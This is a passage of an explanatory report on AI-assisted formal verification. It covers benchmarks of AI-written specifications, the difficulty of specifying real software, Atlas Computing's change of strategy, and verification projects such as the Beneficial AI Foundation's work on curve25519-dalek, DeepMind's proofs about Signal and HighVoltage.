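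VERINA uses hidden tests to judge the specifications, so the score measures agreement with those tests. Ordinary users have no hidden tests, and VeriSpecGen gets the expected answers for its own tests by running a program that an AI wrote. The AI can also misread the request when it writes that program. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. If the AI makes the same wrong guess in the program and the specification, the specification will pass every test.

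#### Models of whole systems

AI has done much worse with TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once, such as a database spread over several machines. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Loyola University Chicago, tested 30 language models. A parser checked each specification's grammar, and a model checker searched every reachable state of a finite version of the system for violations of the required properties.

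The study's headline result, that only 8.6% of specifications were semantically correct, is the average for 25 open-weight models, many of them small, under one style of prompting (56 passes in 650 runs). The best of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, passed on 14 of 26 problems, or 54%. The 25 models scored zero under the other three styles, but mostly because of faults in the experimental set-up, such as files that the checker couldn't find. GPT-5, which the team tested under only one of those styles, passed on seven of the 26. The English descriptions came from comments in existing specifications, which weren't meant as complete requirements.

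The team's next study, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), is more informative, partly because it also includes Claude Opus 4.5. It tested six models with one attempt each at 100 specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but passed the model checker only 16% of the time. The pooled pass rate for the three strongest models was 25% on basic problems and 2% on harder ones.

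The same model scored 86.6% in one study and 16% in another. Part of the difference comes from repair, since the model scored 59.0% on VERINA without VeriSpecGen. Another part comes from having to match names. VERINA supplies the function's signature, but the TLA+ test required the model to match names in a configuration file it was not shown, and its score rose to 26% when the names were supplied. The remaining gap, between 59% and 26%, probably comes mostly from the task itself, because a function's contract relates an input to an output, while a TLA+ specification must describe every step a whole system can take. Models also have only a few hundred public TLA+ modules to learn from.

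The three strongest models produced 30 specifications that satisfied the model checker. Nine of these described a system that never leaves its starting state, which, like the idle bank program, breaks no rules because nothing ever happens. Another nine checked only that the variables held the right kind of value. That leaves 12 meaningful passes in 300 attempts, or 4%.

None of these studies tested a model newer than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Current models probably do better, especially on grammar and names, and a repair loop like VeriSpecGen's might also help with TLA+. But every benchmark of this kind uses problems whose right answers are already settled, so none of them measures how well a model would work for a customer who hasn't decided what the software should do.

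### Software with no agreed specification

According to Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, most software is in that position. People know how to build a verified version of GCC, a huge and widely used compiler, though it would be extremely expensive. Nobody could build a verified web browser, because nobody can define exactly what a browser should do. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (very small operating-system cores) suit formal specification because they have clear boundaries, fairly simple mathematics and users who agree about what they are for. Galois considers them a tiny and unrepresentative group.

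Galois bases this on years of working with clients. When asked for a specification of a giant system, some clients produce two slides and others produce a 7,000-page requirements document. When the system turns out to contradict the document, they say that it doesn't matter or that they changed that part six months ago. When Galois helps them write a better specification, they often have no view on whether to allow a given behaviour because they have never thought about it.

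PDF was hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many working programs. Users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs broken files, and each does so differently. Galois found that most files in a large collection of PDFs were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. It spent several years on a formal specification with the PDF Association, but the result neither matched what real readers do nor captured what Galois thought they should do. Easier proofs would not have helped, and Galois says even Claude can't tell people what they should want from a program.

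This is a serious problem for Atlas's larger ambition. Cryptography is one of Galois' exceptions, so even a very successful Specification IDE would not have shown whether the method could work for most software.

The best reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. Rust's compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust programs have no memory errors, whatever else they do, so a browser could have that guarantee without anyone fully specifying what a browser should do. Galois accepts this, and points out that a test case is already a small partial specification and that developers write tests because they are useful straight away.

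In a more general kind of test, called a property-based test, a programmer states a property that should always hold, and a tool checks it on thousands of random inputs. For *FVSpec*, an ARIA-funded Galois project, researchers collected 11,039 of these tests from real Python projects and used AI agents to translate tests from the collection into Lean specifications. Developers have evidently written down a good deal of what they want their code to do, even if they wouldn't call it a formal specification.

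Partial specifications can still be too weak by accident. *The Specification Spectrum*, an introduction to the subject, illustrates property-based testing with a sorting function that must return a list in which no number is larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass. Random testing can also help find such mistakes, by checking whether a specification accepts plainly wrong outputs. Feng and Sergey's *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that this approach flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in well-known benchmarks as too weak. So experts make the same mistakes as AI, and an automatic check that takes little compute can catch many of them.

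Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, groups these ideas under the name "intent formalization". He wants AI to turn people's informal wishes into whatever checkable form suits the job, such as a few tests, a contract that a program checks as it runs, a full specification that code can be proved to meet, or a description in a specialised language like 3DGen's. He agrees with Galois that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, so he wants tools that make good use of the user's time.

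TiCoder, which he helped develop, does this by writing several candidate programs and looking for an input on which they disagree. It then shows the user that input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short, self-contained problems. Even so, the method seems well suited to Galois' clients, because people who can't answer an abstract question about allowed behaviour may still recognise a wrong result.

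In the bank example, one candidate program might reject a transfer from an account to itself, while another might accept it and leave the balance unchanged. TiCoder could then prompt the customer to choose the right behavior. But if none of the candidates checked who had ordered the transfer, they would all behave the same way, and there would be no difference for TiCoder to show the customer.

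## Atlas's change of strategy and the projects of other organisations

Atlas began to move away from building tools in April 2025, while the Specification IDE was still in progress. Miyazono told supporters that he saw an appetite for large, well-funded efforts in formal verification and in the governance of AI hardware, and that Atlas was drafting proposals for itself or other experts to carry out. By August, its new strategy was to look for important, neglected problems connected with powerful AI and make it easy for specialists to start solving them, in whatever kind of organisation suited the problem.

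Miyazono gave two reasons for the change. He thought that formal verification and hardware governance made more sense at the scale of a focused research organisation (FRO), a time-limited nonprofit team that builds one tool or dataset. He also wrote in February 2026 that many grantmakers complained that they couldn't find organisations with the right skills, contacts and approach to solve the problems they cared about.

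### Starting from the problem

Atlas wants to begin with a problem, design the solution most likely to work, and only then recruit people to carry it out. It planned to hire "field strategists" to do this. Most new organisations begin with a founder who has an idea.

In The Blockchain Socialist's *The Intelligence Curse w/ Evan Miyazono*, a podcast interview from about spring 2026, Miyazono placed Atlas between a think tank, which proposes solutions, and an incubator, which expects a founder to arrive with one. He said a good strategist would know the handful of people certain to have heard of any existing work on a problem, and would have asked all of them. They would also need to persuade someone like a director at a big company to help with something that doesn't exist yet.

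Miyazono looks for cases where AI gives attackers an advantage that another technology could remove. He suggested paying security firms to check the flaws that AI finds, which would help with backlogs like Anthropic's in Project Glasswing. He also wanted better ways to patch systems without restarting them, and digital signatures that would let an AI confirm that a user owns the server it is about to test. None of these ideas needs a formal specification, so Atlas has moved a long way from its founding plan.

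The evidence that the method works is thin. Miyazono says he introduced about seven founders to a problem, a possible solution and a first funder during his time at Protocol Labs and Atlas. That is a good record for one person. But he acknowledges that some of them might have founded something anyway, and his record doesn't show that hired strategists could do the same.

Hiring has also been slow. In November 2025 Miyazono hoped that a small group would start in December or January. By February he was aiming for later in the quarter and still looking for money, and in the interview he said that a lack of funding was limiting Atlas. At some point after March 2026, Atlas Computing's public accounts on Open Collective, a fundraising platform, showed about $167,000 left of the $2.07 million raised. Atlas may hold money elsewhere, since it gained its own tax-exempt status in 2025. It planned a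 conference on formal methods and AI for June 2026. It does not seem to have announced any organisation founded under the new strategy.

### The planned organisation for checking specifications

Miyazono still wants to build specification tools, but outside Atlas. He is now a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that has set up about ten FROs. In the interview he said that he was raising money for another FRO, which would help people decide whether a theorem, software property, contract or part of the tax code has been formalised correctly. Its tools would show people how a specification differs from a variant of it, and when and why the difference would matter.

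Varying the specification itself could catch faults that TiCoder cannot, such as the missing limit on who may order a bank transfer. A tool could add the rule "only the account holder may order a transfer" and ask whether the customer wants it. The AI would still have to generate that rule, but it wouldn't need a program that already contained it.

Miyazono describes an FRO as costing $10–50 million and lasting three to five years. The low end of that range is nearly five times what Atlas had raised through Open Collective. Convergent does not seem to have announced the new organisation.

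### The Beneficial AI Foundation and Signal

In April 2025 Atlas also agreed to work with the Beneficial AI Foundation, Max Tegmark's nonprofit. Atlas would generate and validate specifications, and the Foundation would verify that code met them. The Foundation's first big target was curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. According to the Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, Signal and the anonymity network Tor use it.

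The specifications are mostly about arithmetic. The library works with numbers too big for a processor to handle in one piece, so it stores each as five smaller parts:

*x* = *a*₀ + 2⁵¹*a*₁ + 2¹⁰²*a*₂ + 2¹⁵³*a*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*a*₄

One function rearranges the parts of a number to make them smaller. Its specification requires the new number to leave the same remainder as the old one when divided by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and each new part to stay below a fixed bound. The code is optimised for speed and hard to read, but a mathematician can judge this specification quickly, which makes the library a good place to start but also an easy case.

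To verify the library, the Foundation added specifications and proofs to the Rust code using Verus, and also translated a chosen subset of the functions into Lean (Beneficial AI Foundation, *Curve25519-dalek*). An early, undated count for the Verus project lists 84 functions with specifications, 43 of them with complete proofs. The team probably got much further. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) report in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* that the original verification of the library took three people five months, apparently referring to this project.

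Sun and colleagues then had an AI system produce a new proof in 11.4 hours for $467. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the system started with contracts for the library's main functions and a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts. It wrote the internal specifications and the proofs itself. Even so, proving had become so cheap by August 2026 that the contracts were probably the more valuable part of the work.

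A year after the agreement with Atlas, people were still writing the specifications. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark 2026), a set of slides from April, describes a process in which humans write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable and easy to maintain. Neither partner seems to have published an account of what Atlas supplied.

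#### DeepMind gets there first

The Foundation's larger project is Signal Shot, which it runs with Signal and the nonprofit that develops Lean. They want to verify both the Signal protocol, which is the set of rules by which two phones exchange encrypted messages, and the Rust code that implements it. They plan to prove the protocol secure against a mathematical model of an attacker, prove the individual functions correct, and then connect the two sets of proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) describes the goal as "the first ever formally verified messaging app".

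Google DeepMind reached much of that goal in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people guided one AI agent in writing Lean specifications while other agents searched for proofs on their own. The proofs cover the machine code that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the Rust compiler. They establish, among other properties, forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secure again after a theft). The work took four weeks, according to a report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

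DeepMind also tried its system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and the proofs failed, as they should have. This is a good way to validate a specification, because if it were too weak, the proofs might have succeeded despite the flaws. But it tests only for the kinds of mistakes that people have already found.

Nobody needs to read the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's behaviour that the proofs rest on. Atlas had hoped that specifications would be short enough for careful review. Although these are 250 times shorter than the proofs, 26,000 lines is still a lot of mathematics to check by eye.

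DeepMind also didn't verify the whole Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that DeepMind verified a small program built around Signal's library for one-to-one messaging, and left out much of the library. Signal Shot therefore still has work to do, but it has lost its best argument that companies wouldn't do this kind of work.

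### CSLib

Alexandre Rademaker, a formal methods researcher at Atlas, is the technical lead of CSLib. The project aims to express the concepts of an undergraduate computer science degree in Lean, much as the Mathlib library does for mathematics. Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to Lean.

CSLib gives people who write specifications a shared stock of definitions, so that they don't each have to define a graph or a sorting algorithm and risk getting it slightly wrong. It doesn't prove that any particular product is correct. An error in a shared definition would spread to everything built on it, but many more people would also have a chance to notice it. The library will help most with software that resembles textbook computer science, but it doesn't define what a program like a web browser should do.

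By February 2026 Rademaker had launched the project's website and started to formalise Amazon's bignum library, which does arithmetic on very large numbers. Amazon gave Atlas $75,000 that month, though neither has said publicly that the money was for this work. Three of the six people on CSLib's steering committee are affiliated with Amazon and two more work at Google DeepMind, so both companies evidently see some value in a library that neither owns.

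### HighVoltage

Galois' *High Voltage* describes HighVoltage, an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of C code in the Linux kernel. The code carries out the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. In the handshake, two computers confirm each other's identity and agree on keys. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funds the project.

Galois and Math, Inc., a company that builds AI for formal mathematics, are each working to prove that the same code has no memory errors and follows the WireGuard protocol. Galois uses mature tools for verifying C in the proof assistant Rocq, and Math, Inc. uses newer tools in Lean. If they write their specifications separately, comparing the specifications would be a useful check, since a disagreement would mean that at least one team had misread the protocol.

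The aim is to cut years of expert labour to days or weeks. Galois calls the project "win-win" because it should produce either a proof or a detailed account of what prevented one. This is reasonable if the teams publish a failure as readily as a success. Neither a proof nor such an account seems to be public as of early December 2026.

#### What a verified handshake would leave open

Success would show that the code follows the protocol, but not that the protocol is secure. Researchers had already done a lot of work on the protocol's security, and WireGuard's *Formal Verification* page collects their proofs. Some of these have small gaps. For example, Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson found that WireGuard didn't quite fit the standard mathematical model, so they proved the security of a slightly altered version of the protocol.

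These proofs assume that the protocol's cryptographic building blocks are secure, and nobody has proved that. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a good example. Take a public point *P* on the curve and a secret number *k*, and compute

*Q* = *kP*

Computing *Q* is quick. Recovering *k* from *P* and *Q* is believed to be hopelessly slow, but only because decades of attempts to do it quickly have failed. The Foundation's work on curve25519-dalek proves that the code does its arithmetic correctly and explicitly assumes that recovering *k* is hard. If someone found a fast method, the code would no longer protect secrets, even though all the theorems about it would still be true.

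Such assumptions can fail. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, then a candidate for the US post-quantum standards (those meant to resist quantum computers), in about an hour on a single processor core. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms, so it is not evidence that WireGuard's are affected. It said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

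Although verifying code could not have prevented these weaknesses, it can make the switch to new algorithms safer. Organisations need new implementations of those algorithms, and rushed ones are likely to have bugs. Microsoft already uses its verified version of ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards, in test releases of Windows.

### Whether nonprofits are still needed

Jason Gross left Atlas in April 2025 to work on autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate informal mathematics or requirements into formal statements. He then started a company, Theorem. Atlas had, in effect, helped a specialist found an organisation before doing so became its strategy. Theorem has to find work that customers will pay for, whereas the Foundation can choose a library because many people depend on it.

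This difference used to be a strong argument for nonprofits, since nobody profits much from verifying free software, but it is weaker now. DeepMind verified Signal's code without owning it. Runtime Verification's *Posts by Natalie Klaus* (2026) describes how that company verified part of the Linux kernel's code for isolating programs from one another, and found a bug while writing the specification. Microsoft and DeepMind have published their proofs, so nonprofits are also not the only ones working in the open.

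Amazon sells a product that resembles Miyazono's planned tools. It translates a written policy, such as a company's HR handbook, into formal rules. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, users refine the rules by trying test cases, and the product then checks whether an AI agent's output complies with them.

Governments are also funding formal verification, so a small nonprofit no longer needs to persuade them that it matters. ARIA's £20 million call is worth more than twelve times what Atlas had raised on Open Collective, and Math, Inc. (2026) credits a DARPA programme with supporting its formal proof about sphere packing. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA and then RAND's cybersecurity initiative, was due to become head of ARIA in February 2026.

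Lean is the best argument for nonprofit work on shared tools. DeepMind, Microsoft and Runtime Verification all used it, and its developer is a nonprofit focused research organisation (FRO) with 20 engineers. Each company gains from a good proof assistant, but none has much to gain from funding one alone. The same is true of shared definitions like CSLib's. The Foundation's proofs have also been useful to others. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, turned the Foundation's Lean version of curve25519-dalek into a benchmark for AI provers.

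Nonprofits could also check other people's specifications. A company that announces a proof about its own product has an incentive to choose a specification that looks impressive and is easy to meet. Somebody independent should read the specification, and the Foundation has started to make this easier with VeriLib, a website that shows which steps of a verified project lack proofs and what the rest of the project assumes without proof. Runtime Verification reports that AI sometimes got the specification wrong, which suggests that reviewers will find plenty of errors.

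So nonprofits have little reason to compete with companies to produce proofs, but good reason to maintain shared tools and scrutinise specifications. Miyazono's planned organisation would do both. It still has to raise at least $10 million and show that its tools can do more than Amazon's product.
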